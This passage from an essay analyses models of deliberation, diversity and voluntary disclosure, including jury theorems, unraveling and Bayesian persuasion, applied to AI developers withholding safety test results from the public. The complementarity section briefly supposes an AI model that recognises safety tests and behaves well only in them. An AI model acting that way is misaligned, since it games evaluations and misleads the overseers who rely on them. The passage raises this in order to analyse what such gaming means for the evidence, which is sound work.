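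Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, found that the result depends on that random landscape. With everything else unchanged, groups of the best performers did better on smoother landscapes, where similar solutions have similar scores and expertise makes more sense. Diverse groups did better again when the pool of available heuristics was larger. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the original models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models are not reliable evidence of when it does.

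Romaniega also proved an "ability trumps diversity" theorem in the same framework. In his version, members can disagree, and a discussion ends if one member undoes another's move. A varied group in which one member makes a mistake at a single point can then settle on a poor solution, and a group whose members never make things worse outperforms it. He doesn't claim that the theorem has any social implications, and it depends on its assumptions as much as the original theorem does. At every point where the answer isn't obvious, somebody in his "ability group" must also be able to make progress, so the group still needs some diversity. But the theorem undermines Landemore's claim that an extra participant can at most cause delay, which holds only if the others reliably recognise and reject bad proposals.

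In the conference draft *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, Landemore and Sakai (2024) reply that all theorems contain their conclusions in their premises, and that this doesn't make Condorcet's any less surprising. This is a fair defence of the theorem's interest, but it doesn't show that the premises are true of citizens, as an argument for democracy must. They concede that nobody has formally proved "numbers trump ability". After a systematic review that began with 2,662 publications citing Hong and Page's work, Landemore and Sakai conclude that the models generally support inclusion when a problem is deeply uncertain, and that experts should have more power as it becomes more predictable.

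The argument still supports a modest claim. If a group's members can all recognise an improvement, adding someone who searches for solutions differently can help where adding another person who searches the same way would not. This is a good reason to be wary of any small, uniform body of decision-makers, but it does not establish that a random group is generally better than a group of experts.

Landemore's argument from uncertainty also doesn't apply to everything the public doesn't know. She means uncertainty about the world, such as which problems will arise. If a developer has run a test and kept the result to itself, the public is uncertain because it hasn't seen the result, and new ways of thinking are a poor substitute for reading it.

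### Recognising a better option

Every model in this dispute that shows a benefit from diversity relies on the shared value function. The agents may search very differently, but when one of them proposes a solution, the others see its true score. Landemore accepts this condition, and writes that the best solution must be obvious to all participants once they think of it. The condition is reasonable for a mathematical proof that others can check or an engine they can test, but much less so for a policy whose effects depend on facts that most of the group don't have.

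Suppose that three citizens are looking for the best policy on AI training runs. They have five options, from laxest to strictest. The table gives each option's true value and the value it appears to have on the public evidence. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Option | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Permit all runs | 20 | 60 |
| 2. Require safety reports | 50 | 75 |
| 3. License the companies | 40 | 50 |
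| 4. Cap the size of runs | 80 | 65 |
| 5. Halt all runs | 60 | 30 |

The runs are more dangerous than the public evidence suggests, so the lax options look too good and the strict ones too bad. Each citizen has her own search rule:

- **Tighten:** try the next stricter option.
- **Relax:** try the next laxer option.
- **Skip:** try the options two places away, and take the better one if it is an improvement.

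If the citizens know the true values and start from option 1, Tighten takes them to option 2, where both Tighten and Relax are stuck. Skip then takes them to option 4, which nobody can improve on. They also reach option 4 from every other starting point, because it is the only option where all three rules are stuck. No single rule reaches option 4 from every starting point. The best rule, Skip, averages a score of 68 over the five starting points, and three citizens who all used it would also average 68. So far the example works as Hong and Page's model predicts.

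If the citizens have only the public evidence, the same three rules take them to option 2 from every starting point. They believe they have found a policy worth 75, but its true value is 50. They searched well, since each move took them to an option with a higher apparent value. Adding a fourth citizen with a different search rule would not change the result, because option 2 has the highest apparent value and nobody would move away from it.

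The group's diversity even does some harm here. A citizen with the same public evidence who used only Tighten would reach policies with an average true value of 64, because from some starting points she would get stuck at option 4 or 5 before finding the option that looks best. The same effect occurs in Dietrich and List's model of voting, where a larger electorate follows misleading evidence more reliably.

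Now suppose a developer has a test result that reveals the true values, and its representative joins the discussion using Skip. At option 2 she proposes a move to option 4. To the citizens this looks like a fall from 75 to 65, so the citizen who uses Skip proposes going back. If the representative can't show them the test result, they have only her word that option 4 is better. They might trust her, but the model doesn't include trust, and a company with a commercial interest in the decision would have to earn it. If she publishes the result and the others can interpret it, they will all see that option 4 is better.

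But publishing the evidence wouldn't necessarily give everyone the same values. Romaniega objects that the shared value function suits technical problems better than politics, because citizens also disagree about what is good and just. He cites the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who doubts that people with different standards will converge on any one proposal. As in the earlier vote on training runs, citizens who agreed about the danger could still rank the five options differently.

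### What outsiders can add

The example also supports an argument for disclosure. Suppose the developer's staff know the true values but all use Tighten. Starting from option 1, they move to option 2, which has a true value of 50, and get stuck there. The citizens, who have all three rules but only the public evidence, also end up at option 2. If the staff show the citizens their evidence, the citizens will find option 4, which has a true value of 80. The evidence and the variety of search rules together lead to a much better option here than either does alone.

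A company can have good reason to share its evidence even if it has interpreted every result correctly. Its staff may have overlooked a policy, a safeguard or a further test that somebody with a different background would think of. An economist or a hospital safety officer might see a use for a result that the engineers who produced it had set aside. But outsiders can only help if they see enough of the evidence to judge whether their suggestions are improvements, as analysts do when they study the records of an AI incident.

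The strength of this argument depends on how alike the developers are. They may hire from the same universities, use similar tests and read one another's papers, so they would tend to get stuck in the same places. But they also compete, which gives each a reason to look where the others have not. The Hong–Page theorem can't show how alike they are, because it assumes that the best agents are similar. Evidence that the developers had all missed the same kinds of risk would strengthen the argument.

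The argument also doesn't show how many outsiders should see the evidence. In the example, one citizen for each search rule is enough, and a million more who used the same rules would add nothing. A varied panel of researchers could provide much of the benefit, and the companies could provide some of it by hiring more varied staff. Landemore's point about uncertainty is a reason to go beyond a panel, since whoever chose its members would have to guess which kinds of thinking a new risk would require. People may also hold different pieces of evidence, and this kind of diversity may call for different arrangements. In *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, Gomez and Lazer (2019) simulated problem solving in networks. They found that it was best to mix people with different abilities, but that in the long run it was better to keep people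 with similar knowledge together.

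## The case from public deliberation

Discussion before a vote lets people combine what each of them knows. A nurse can report what went wrong on her ward, an engineer can explain why a proposed safeguard would fail, and somebody else may notice that two arguments for the same policy contradict each other. Discussion continues after the vote, when citizens see what a policy has done and press their representatives to correct it.

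### Learning from results

Anderson's preference for Dewey, an American philosopher of the early twentieth century, rests partly on this learning after the vote. In *The Epistemology of Democracy* she compared how well his account, Condorcet's theorem and Hong and Page's theorem represent three features of real democracies: the participants know different things, they talk as well as vote, and they get feedback on their decisions. Only Dewey's account can represent all three. Condorcet's voters need not differ from one another, and talking may make their votes less independent. Hong and Page's problem solvers differ and build on one another's proposals, but they immediately know each proposal's true value, so they have nothing to learn by trying it out.

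Dewey wanted people to treat policies as working hypotheses, which they would try out, watch closely and revise. He wanted experts to investigate and make the facts known, and citizens to judge what those facts mean for their common concerns. He wrote that the wearer of a shoe knows that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to mend it. He accepted that majority rule by itself is as foolish as its critics say, but he thought it never operates by itself, because debate comes before the vote and changes what people vote for.

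On one reading, Dewey thought a decision succeeds if people are satisfied with its practical results after thinking them over, whether or not it meets an independent standard. This makes it somewhat easier to check whether a democracy decides well, since villagers can see whether their trees are growing back without first settling what justice requires. But people can only be satisfied or dissatisfied with results they know about.

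Suppose a legislature allows a new kind of AI system in a few hospitals. It thinks there is a 9% probability that the system is dangerous, and it will permit wider use once the probability falls below 5%. A dangerous system would cause an accident in 30% of years, and a safe one never would. (These numbers are invented.) If every accident becomes public, five years without one lower the probability of danger to 1.6%. If only a third of accidents become public, five years without a known accident lower it only to 5.5%, so the trial should continue. Citizens who wrongly believed they heard of every accident would arrive at 1.6% and allow the system in every hospital.

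When a system really is dangerous, hiding accidents also delays the public in learning that it is. The public would have an 83% chance of learning of at least one accident within five years if all accidents were made public, but only a 41% chance if a third were.

The hospital trial works because each accident is limited and the legislature can withdraw the system afterwards. If the first failure would be a disaster, elections and protests come too late to prevent it. Years without a disaster are also weak evidence of safety. If a dangerous technology had a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, ten years without one would only lower the probability that the technology is dangerous from 9% to 8.2%. People have to learn about such a risk from small tests and near misses instead. When a frontier developer runs those tests, part of the experiment that Dewey wanted the public to learn from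 happens inside a company.

Dewey would have seen this as a serious obstacle. He thought a public could not exist without full publicity about the consequences that concern it, and that nobody could say how well ordinary people would judge policy until open inquiry had replaced secrecy and propaganda. He also wanted the findings of such inquiry published in time to affect decisions.

### A model of sharing and absorbing

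Dewey's account gives reasons to expect discussion to help, but no way to calculate how much. *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2024) offers a way to do so. In its model, a group chooses between two options that are equally likely to be correct. The evidence comes from several *sources*, which can be facts, arguments, intuitions or personal experiences. Each source yields a number, positive if it supports option A and negative if it supports option B. Numbers further from zero represent stronger support.

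Each source's number is drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on +1 if A is correct and on −1 if B is correct. The standard deviation, σ, measures how noisy the source is. With σ = 2, a single source points to the correct option about 69% of the time. Each person adds up the numbers from the sources she knows and votes for the option that the total favours. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that she could not do better with that evidence by voting any other way.

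Discussion takes place in two steps, and then the group votes. Each person first shares each of her sources with a certain probability, since she may find an intuition hard to put into words or prefer to keep quiet. Everyone who didn't know a shared source then absorbs it with a certain probability, since listeners may lack the concepts to follow it.

A majority vote without discussion can waste evidence in three ways:

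- **Overcounting widespread evidence.** A source that many voters know affects many votes, even if it is weak.
- **Neglecting evidential inequality.** A voter with a great deal of strong evidence has one vote, as does a voter with almost none.
- **Neglecting complementarity.** Some pieces of evidence say little separately and a lot in combination, and voters who each know one piece cannot combine them.

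Complementarity matters for AI testing because a finding with a likelihood ratio of 1 can be decisive once people combine it with what they already know. Suppose that a model behaves well in a published safety test, which lowers the probability of danger from 9% to about 2%. The developer also knows that the model can recognise tests. If safe and dangerous models are equally likely to have this ability, this finding alone does not change the probability of danger. But if any model that recognises a test will behave well in it, the published result is no evidence of safety, and the probability goes back up to 9%.

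Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that discussion never worsens this third failure for evidence the group already has, provided nobody forgets what they knew. Discussion's effect on the other two failures is less predictable.

They also prove two jury theorems, one for a vote without discussion and one for a vote after it. Both set a ceiling, as Dietrich and List's model does, and here the ceiling is the competence of a person who knew every source. Without discussion, a growing group approaches the ceiling if each voter is more likely than not to know all the sources. This condition is demanding. With five sources, each voter would have to know each one with a probability above 87%, because 0.87 to the fifth power is about one half.

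The condition is much easier to meet after discussion, because people have a second chance to learn about each source. In one of their examples, each voter starts with a 20% probability of knowing any given source and has an 85% probability of absorbing it once somebody shares it, which is almost certain to happen in a large group. Each voter then has an 88% probability of knowing each source, which is just enough for the majority to approach the ceiling. Discussion is therefore useful here, although it was not in Condorcet's setting.

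### The efficiency gap and the information gap

The height of the ceiling depends on the number of sources and on how noisy they are. If A is correct and there are S sources, their numbers add up to S on average, with a standard deviation of σ√S. The average total is therefore √S/σ standard deviations above zero, and the probability that the total favours the correct option is

P = Φ(√S/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Five sources with σ = 2 give Φ(1.118), or 0.868. If the group loses one of them, the remaining four give Φ(1), or 0.841.

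A real group usually falls short of this ceiling, for two reasons. Its members may make poor use of evidence that some of them have, which creates an *efficiency gap*, or some of the evidence may be unknown to all of them, which creates an *information gap*. To measure these gaps, Dietrich and Spiekermann consider a hypothetical person who knows everything that at least one member knows. The efficiency gap is how much more often this person would be right than the majority is. The information gap is the difference between how often this person would be right and the ceiling.

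Evidence that only a firm holds can create either an efficiency gap or an information gap, depending on who belongs to the group. Suppose the fifth source is an internal test result that only a developer's staff know. If the staff are members, the group has all five sources, and someone who knew them all would be right 86.8% of the time. While the staff keep quiet, the other members can reach at most 84.1%, and the shortfall is an efficiency gap. If the group is a parliamentary committee, a citizens' jury or the electorate of another country, the staff are probably not members. The group then has only four sources, so even a perfect discussion leaves it at 84.1%, and the missing 2.7 percentage points are an information gap.

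Discussion can close the efficiency gap but not the information gap, because it only spreads what at least one participant already knows. Dietrich and Spiekermann allow for one exception, which is that two shared arguments may prompt somebody to think of a third that nobody had at the start. New arguments often arise this way, but discussion can't produce the result of a laboratory test. Outsiders would have to get access to the model and run the test themselves.

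A group can also close the information gap by adding members, such as by inviting the developer's engineers to testify. This turns the information gap into an efficiency gap, which discussion can close if the engineers share what they know. A national electorate doesn't need to invite the staff, because they are already citizens. But if their contracts forbid them to speak, they will not share the result, and more discussion among everyone else will not change that. In that case the name "efficiency gap" is slightly misleading, because it suggests that the public has handled its evidence badly.

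A loss of 2.7 points may seem tolerable. It is so small because all five sources are equally noisy, and a developer's direct test of its own model could be much more informative than anything outsiders have. Suppose that the fifth source has σ = 0.5 while the other four still have σ = 2. Dietrich and Spiekermann do not calculate this case, but their general model includes the rule for it. When sources are independent and differ only in noise, voters should divide each number by the square of its σ before adding, so the sharp source counts sixteen times as much as each of the others. The formula becomes

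P = Φ(√(4/2² + 1/0.5²)) = Φ(√5) ≈ 0.987.

The table compares this with some other cases.

| What every voter knows | Probability that the vote is correct |
|---|---|
| Four ordinary sources | 84.1% |
| Five ordinary sources | 86.8% |
| Four ordinary sources and the sharp one, all counted equally | 89.3% |
| Four ordinary sources, and an honest engineer's word on which option the sharp one favours | 98.0% |
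| Four ordinary sources and the sharp one, weighted correctly | 98.7% |

Without the sharp source, voters are wrong about twelve times as often as when they have it and weight it correctly. If they have it but treat it as one source among five, they lose most of the benefit. A developer that publishes a striking result among dozens of routine ones, without explaining how reliable each test is, may leave the public little better informed.

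More surprisingly, the fourth row shows that voters would hardly need to see the data if they could rely on an engineer to report honestly which way her test points. The sharp source by itself favours the correct option 97.7% of the time, so her word would be evidence of about 43 to 1. Voters need to see the evidence mainly because they can't be sure that a company's representative is honest or has interpreted the test correctly.

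### When discussion makes a vote worse

Dietrich and Spiekermann also simulated groups of nine people, mostly with five sources and σ = 2, running each setting a million times. When people shared readily, and no source or person was at an advantage, discussion made the majority more reliable. But they found four kinds of situation in which it can do harm:

- people start out with separate evidence, so that few of them know the same things;
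- people share very little but absorb almost everything they hear;
- some sources are much easier to share than others;
- some sources are much easier to absorb than others.

The harm always came from overcounting. A few pieces of evidence spread to almost everybody and drowned out the rest.

A little discussion can be worse than none, even if a lot of discussion would be better than either. Suppose that nine people each know one source that nobody else knows. Each is right about 69% of the time, and their errors are independent, so a majority vote without discussion is right about 89% of the time. If one of them, chosen at random, shares her source and everybody absorbs it, that one noisy source affects all nine votes, and the majority is right only about 80% of the time. If everybody shared and absorbed everything, the majority would be right 93% of the time.

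Dietrich and Spiekermann think that this starting point, which is also Condorcet's, has biased the debate against discussion, because real voters rarely have such separate evidence. They are probably right about most political questions. But where people have their own experiences, as with widely used AI tools, a single well-publicised incident could outweigh what millions of users have separately noticed.

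The third and fourth situations are familiar from debates about technology. A developer can put a short, reassuring summary in a press release, while an expert may need an hour to explain the reasons for doubting a test. Alarming evidence can have the same advantage, as when a transcript of a chatbot threatening its user spreads faster than statistics on how rarely that happens. In both cases, the public absorbs the evidence that is easier to convey, whatever its quality.

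Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude from these results that discussion should be *participatory*, so that everyone shares a substantial part of what they know, and *neutral*, so that no source has an advantage over another. They do not require everyone to contribute equally. An engineer with the most to report may speak for most of the meeting, as long as she shares alarming results as readily as reassuring ones. They conjecture from simulations of small groups that such discussion improves decisions, but they have not proved it. They also mention people who share only the evidence that favours one side, but they don't calculate the effect.

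### Who speaks up

In *Deliberation and epistemic democracy*, Ding and Pivato (2021) show how people with honest motives can still share only the evidence that supports their own side. Everyone in their model wants the group to find the correct answer, but explaining a piece of evidence takes time and effort, so people do it only if they think the group is about to make a mistake. Those who agree with the current majority stay silent, while those who disagree disclose evidence for their own view, one piece at a time. Everyone updates their opinion as new evidence comes in, and some may change sides. The discussion ends when nobody is willing or able to add anything.

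Whether deliberation leads to the decision that full disclosure would have produced depends partly on who may speak when. Ding and Pivato prove that if one dissenter speaks at a time and everybody reconsiders after each contribution, the group always reaches that decision under three conditions: no two people privately hold the same piece of evidence, at least one person's private evidence is evenly balanced, and either the public evidence is balanced at the start or somebody disagrees with it. If all dissenters speak before anybody reconsiders, the public evidence can shift so far to one side that the group gets stuck there. Their guarantee for that procedure holds only if at most four people have private evidence that leans one way or the other, and it needs further conditions.

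Deliberation can fail to bring out private evidence when nobody disagrees at the start. Suppose the public has two reassuring pieces of evidence about a class of training runs, and each of three developers privately holds a different alarming piece. All five pieces are equally strong. Each developer knows of two reassuring pieces and one alarming piece, so each believes the runs should go ahead, as does the public. Since nobody disagrees, nobody discloses anything, and the group unanimously permits the runs although the evidence favours a halt by three to two. No developer has lied or acted from greed, and none holds decisive evidence alone.

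Ding and Pivato leave out evidence that no member has, on the ground that it "will never be learned by the group". In their analysis, neither order of speaking can reveal it.

Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, ask how often this kind of discussion goes wrong in a large group. They assume a fixed set of equally strong pieces of evidence and define the better option as the one that more pieces support, whereas in Dietrich and Spiekermann's model even the complete evidence can mislead. Each person first finds the same number of pieces at random, as if by searching online for a set time, and forms an opinion from them. The group then votes. In each round after that, everyone who disagrees with the latest result shares all their evidence for their own side, everyone absorbs it, and the group votes again.

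Suppose there are 100 pieces of evidence, 60 for halting the training runs and 40 for permitting them. If each person starts with 39 pieces, an average of about 23 will favour a halt, and a large group's first vote will almost certainly be to halt. By chance, however, some people will have found more evidence for permitting the runs. There are enough of these dissenters to hold all 40 pieces for permitting between them, and they disclose them all. Everyone now knows 40 reasons to permit the runs and at most 39 to halt them, so the second vote is unanimously for permitting. The discussion ends because no one disagrees, and most of the evidence for a halt is never disclosed.

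According to Bauer and Haret's theorem, if each person starts with 40 pieces or fewer, the probability that the group ends up with the worse option in this way approaches 1 as the group grows. (The theorem covers odd numbers of pieces, which rule out ties in a person's first opinion.) If each person starts with 41 to 64 pieces, the second vote is still wrong, but a few people hold out because they have found so many reasons to halt. They are now the dissenters, so they disclose all 60 pieces and everybody changes back. If each person starts with 69 pieces or more, the majority never changes its mind.

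The improvement in the middle range is less dependable than it sounds, because the theorem describes a group that grows without limit. With 41 pieces each, a person would hold out only if all of hers favoured a halt. That would happen to about one person in ten trillion, so no electorate is large enough to count on having one. In simulations of finite groups, the improvement came gradually. Bauer and Haret think the range where discussion fails may be more realistic, since few people investigate a question so thoroughly before they form an opinion.

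They also found that the group can do better if evidence for the better option is somewhat harder to find. Its supporters then start out as a minority, so they speak first, and their evidence decides the outcome. We should therefore be cautious about the common remedy of publicising the better option's evidence somewhat more widely, which could give it an early majority whose members feel no need to explain themselves. The model leaves out a good deal, though, including strategic behaviour and people's ability to reject evidence. In real debates, supporters of a popular policy often do defend it.

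When a group fails in this way, its members together still have all the evidence they need, and a better procedure could bring it out. A chair could ask everyone to share all their evidence, whichever side it favours, or could let people speak one at a time, as in Ding and Pivato's more reliable procedure. Their proof does not, however, cover people whose evidence overlaps. Bauer and Haret favour rules that let people keep replying to one another.

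No procedure for discussion can bring out evidence that none of the participants has. Suppose that only a developer holds 21 of the 60 pieces that favour a halt, and that its staff take no part in the discussion. The other participants share everything they have, listen carefully and count correctly. They find 39 reasons to halt and 40 to permit, so they choose to permit, which is the worse option. If exactly 20 of the pieces favouring a halt were missing, the two sides would be tied, and if more than 20 were missing, full discussion would always lead to the wrong answer.

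In Bauer and Haret's model, losing fewer pieces also does some harm, even when the remaining evidence still favours the better option. The group fails if people start with 40 pieces or fewer, a threshold that depends only on how many pieces favour permitting the runs. If 10 of the reasons to halt are missing, people still need more than 40 pieces but must find them among 90, so the developer has made the public's search harder.

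These calculations assume that people learn nothing from the absence of evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann make this assumption explicit in their basic model, where the sources a person happens to know do not depend on which option is correct. This is reasonable when jurors overlook a detail, but less so when a company decides what to release after seeing the results. A legislative committee may hear from a former employee that a certain test took place. If it asks for the result and the company refuses, the committee learns something from the refusal. How much it learns depends on whether the company would also have withheld a reassuring result.

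## The view that firms will disclose without being obliged to

A company that refuses to show a test result gives people a reason to suspect the worst. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that, under certain conditions, this suspicion leads nearly every firm to disclose. If their reasoning applies to frontier developers, most private evidence will reach voters without a law requiring disclosure. The economist Stephen Ross had argued in 1979 that firms' own incentives make compulsory disclosure unnecessary and undesirable.

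### How unraveling works

Suppose five developers have each run the same safety test, with results of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, where 1 is the safest possible. The public knows the five results but not which firm got which. Each firm wants its system to seem as safe as possible to the public. It can disclose its result or stay silent, but it can't fake one.

If all five stay silent, the public's best estimate for each is the average, 0.5. That can't last:

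1. The firm with 0.9 discloses, because people would otherwise take it for a 0.5. The average of the silent firms falls to 0.4.
2. The firm with 0.7 now does better by disclosing, and the average falls to 0.3.
3. The firm with 0.5 discloses, and the average falls to 0.2.
4. The firm with 0.3 discloses. The public then knows that the last firm has 0.1, whether or not it says so.

Economists call this process *unraveling*. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* uses the same idea in the general proof, for a firm and its investors. In any group of silent firms, those with better-than-average results gain by disclosing them. Only a firm with the worst possible result can stay silent, and investors can infer that result from its silence.

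Vague statements don't help a firm either. If it announces only that its result is "at least 0.3", a suspicious public will assume exactly 0.3, since a firm with a better result would have named a higher figure. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, note that firms still disclose fully in many versions of the model that allow such partial statements.

This is an attractive argument for an epistemic democrat. It works on selfish firms, and no official has to know which results to ask for. Voters need no technical skill beyond the ability to read a disclosed result and to distrust a missing one. But it has four requirements:

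- outsiders can verify the evidence;
- disclosing it costs the firm nothing;
- the audience knows that the firm has it;
- the audience treats silence as bad news.

### Verification and cost

Without verification, a firm with a result of 0.1 can claim 0.9, so no one has reason to believe a claim of 0.9, and the safest firm can't show that it is safer than the others. Models of unraveling usually assume that audits or the threat of a lawsuit keep disclosed results truthful. Voluntary disclosure therefore depends on some law, at least against fraud, even if no law requires firms to disclose.

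Verification also has to cover the results a firm chooses not to show. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model is cheaper over its lifetime. The chart may be accurate, but the buyer doesn't know what other comparisons the salesman could have shown. Similarly, if a system passes ten of twenty safety tests and its developer publishes only those ten, the published results look the same as if the developer had run ten tests and the system had passed them all.

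Disclosure costs weaken the view less than one might expect. Suppose that results are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that disclosing one costs the firm c, measured on the same scale as the public's estimate. In the models that Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia published in the early 1980s, the firm discloses only results above a threshold T. A firm whose result is exactly T does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so T − c must equal the average of the hidden results, T/2, which gives T = 2c. If c is 0.1, the firm hides every result below 0.2. The public can still infer that a silent firm's result is below 0.2, which may be enough for it to vote for a halt.

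That inference is harder if only the firm knows the cost of disclosure. A developer might reasonably say that publishing a test of whether its model can help make a weapon would teach people how to make one. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it is withholding the result because of this danger or because the result is bad. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models such private, uncertain costs and finds that the uncertainty can also lead firms to disclose unfavourable news systematically. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) considers firms that privately know how old their last observation is. In its model, any positive cost of certifying that age prevents full disclosure, and firms with stale observations stay silent.

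### When nobody knows whether the firm has run the test

Ronald Dye's 1985 model removes the third requirement. The firm may or may not have evidence, and a firm without any can't prove that it has none. A firm with a bad result can therefore stay silent, because outsiders can't tell it apart from a firm that never ran the test.

Let k be the probability, in the public's eyes, that the firm has run the test, and let the results again be spread evenly from 0 to 1. The firm hides results below some threshold T. A silent firm has then either not run the test, in which case its expected result is 0.5, or run it and got a result below T, which is T/2 on average. Weighting these two cases by how likely they are gives the public's estimate for a silent firm. At the threshold, the firm gains nothing by disclosing or by hiding, so the estimate must equal T:

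T = [(1 − k) × 0.5 + kT × T/2] / [(1 − k) + kT].

The solution is T = r/(1 + r), where r is the square root of 1 − k.

| Probability that the firm has run the test | Results that stay hidden | Share of silent firms that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | below 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | below 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | below 0.09 | 90% |
| 100% | none | none |

Unraveling, shown in the last row, breaks down quickly as the public becomes less sure that the firm has evidence. Even when that probability is 90%, the firm can hide nearly a quarter of its possible results. The public knows the firm's strategy, and its estimate for silent firms is correct on average, but it can't tell which of them are dangerous.

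Firms hide the worst results, which are also the most likely to change a vote. Suppose that the public wants to halt any system with an expected result below 0.2, and that k is 50%. Of 1,000 firms, about 500 have run the test, and about 100 of those have a result below 0.2 and stay silent. The public estimates a result of 0.41 for every silent firm, so it lets them all go ahead. About 290 firms publish their results, all above 0.41, but the public would have permitted those systems anyway.

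The public would halt a system because of a firm's silence alone only if it were about 94% sure that the firm had run the test. It would then also halt the systems of the few firms that hadn't run the test, which would at least give those firms a good reason to run it.

The prediction that firms hide their very worst results depends on what the firms want. In Dye's model, the firm cares only about looking good. Hummel and colleagues find that a firm whose interests are more or less aligned with its audience's discloses extremely bad news and withholds moderately bad news. A developer whose own staff would suffer in a disaster might well disclose a result of 0.02 but might still withhold one of 0.15, which would also have justified a halt. For both kinds of firm, Hummel and colleagues prove that full disclosure is never an equilibrium once the audience doubts whether the firm has evidence.

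Dye's model also treats the probability that a firm tests as fixed, whereas a real firm decides whether to test. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) works through an example in which a firm gathers evidence only if doing so is cheap enough and the cost of certifying the result is neither too high nor too low. Otherwise the firm never learns the answer, so it has nothing to disclose to the public.

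### Whether people distrust silence

Even if everyone knows a result exists, people may not draw the right conclusion when they don't see it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed it. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and receivers earned more for more accurate ones. With complete unraveling, a receiver who saw nothing would guess 1.

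Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, so senders gained by withholding unfavourable numbers.

In the example with evenly spread safety results, suppose the public's estimate for a silent firm is halfway between 0.5, the estimate if people inferred nothing from its silence, and the true average of the hidden results. The firm then hides results below one third, even though everyone knows it has run the test.

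The finding about feedback makes it harder to apply unraveling to elections. Receivers in a laboratory can play many rounds and learn what the senders were hiding, but voters seldom get such feedback on decisions about new technology. We also can't infer from a laboratory game with small stakes how suspicious voters would be of an AI company, since many may already distrust it. But voters can distrust a company without knowing which result it has withheld.

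### When the audience is an electorate

A seller who stays silent loses suspicious customers even if the others keep buying. In a majority vote, however, a firm that has persuaded 60% of voters loses nothing by alarming the other 40%. If most voters see nothing suspicious in a firm's silence, the minority who correctly infer that it is hiding something can't change the decision, so they put no pressure on the firm to disclose.

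A firm may also be able to win a vote without hiding anything, by choosing which test to run. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, study a politician who wants voters to approve a proposal and designs a pilot test of it. The voters see the test's design and result, which are their only evidence, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In the simplest example, there are three voters and three equally likely states of the world. In each state, a different voter gains 1.1 from the proposal and the other two lose 1 each. Without a test, each voter expects to lose 0.3, so all three reject it.

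The politician designs a test that rules out exactly one state. If it rules out the state in which C would gain, A and B each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1. Both now expect a small gain, so they outvote C. Whichever state the test rules out, two voters are in this position, so the proposal always passes. Each voter is worse off on average than without the test, even though its result was true and they all interpreted it correctly.

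Disagreement about who should win isn't essential. Alonso and Câmara show that a majority can end up worse off even if all the voters would make the same decision once they knew the truth. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. Of 100 AI systems, 20 are safe, 12 are moderately dangerous and 68 are very dangerous. Everyone would approve the safe ones and reject the others, but voters differ in how much they fear each danger:

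| Voter | Safe | Moderately dangerous | Very dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | −10 |
| B | +1 | −3 | −4 |
| C | +1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The developer designs a test with three possible reports. The first covers 12 safe systems and all 12 moderately dangerous ones, and A and C are just willing to approve these. The second covers the other 8 safe systems and 2 very dangerous ones, and B and C approve all 10. The third covers the remaining 66 very dangerous systems, which the voters reject. The majority therefore approves 14 dangerous systems. A loses 12 in total, on systems she voted against, and B loses 24. Without the test, A and B would have rejected everything and lost nothing.

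Alonso and Câmara's remedy is a stricter voting rule. Under unanimity, each report has to satisfy both A and B, and in this example the developer can get fewer than 7 dangerous systems approved, none of them very dangerous. A stricter rule can also lead voters to reject too much, but it forces the developer to supply a more informative test. Voters might prefer to promise to reject any system without a full test, but a majority persuaded by a fairly informative result will want to break that promise.

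Having some evidence of their own does not necessarily protect voters from this. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Large Elections*, consider an electorate whose private signals would lead it to the right answer, as in Condorcet's theorem. They prove that a biased sender who gives these voters additional information can bring about any outcome in some equilibrium. The proof does not show how likely this is, and it requires that the sender can give different voters different messages. But it does show that more voluntary information from an interested party does not always help.

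### Reputation, competition and staff

Defenders of voluntary disclosure can fairly reply that firms face more pressure than these models include. Smith cites work by Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues, who found that the standard models can't explain how often managers issue forecasts of bad news. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear a lawsuit if they delay.

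But reputation also has a less helpful side effect. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) considers a management that follows Dye's threshold only some of the time. Suppose it does so in half of cases and discloses everything in the other half, and the public is 90% sure it has run the test. Silence is then less suspicious, so when the firm does withhold, it can hide results up to 0.30 instead of 0.24. It hides fewer results overall (about 15% rather than 24%), but its reputation lets it hide some results between 0.24 and 0.30 that it would otherwise have had to publish.

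Competition between firms can increase or reduce disclosure. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models several firms with separate evidence about the same question, such as how dangerous a class of training runs is. If neither disclosure nor concealment has a downside in itself, each firm discloses exactly what it would disclose alone. If disclosure does have a downside, for instance because it helps rivals, additional firms make each one disclose less. A firm on the verge of disclosing thinks its evidence is more favourable to it than the public infers from its silence. It expects the other firms' evidence to move the public towards the truth, and so towards its own view, which means it gains less from disclosing. The public can end up worse off with two firms than with one, even if the firms want opposite decisions.

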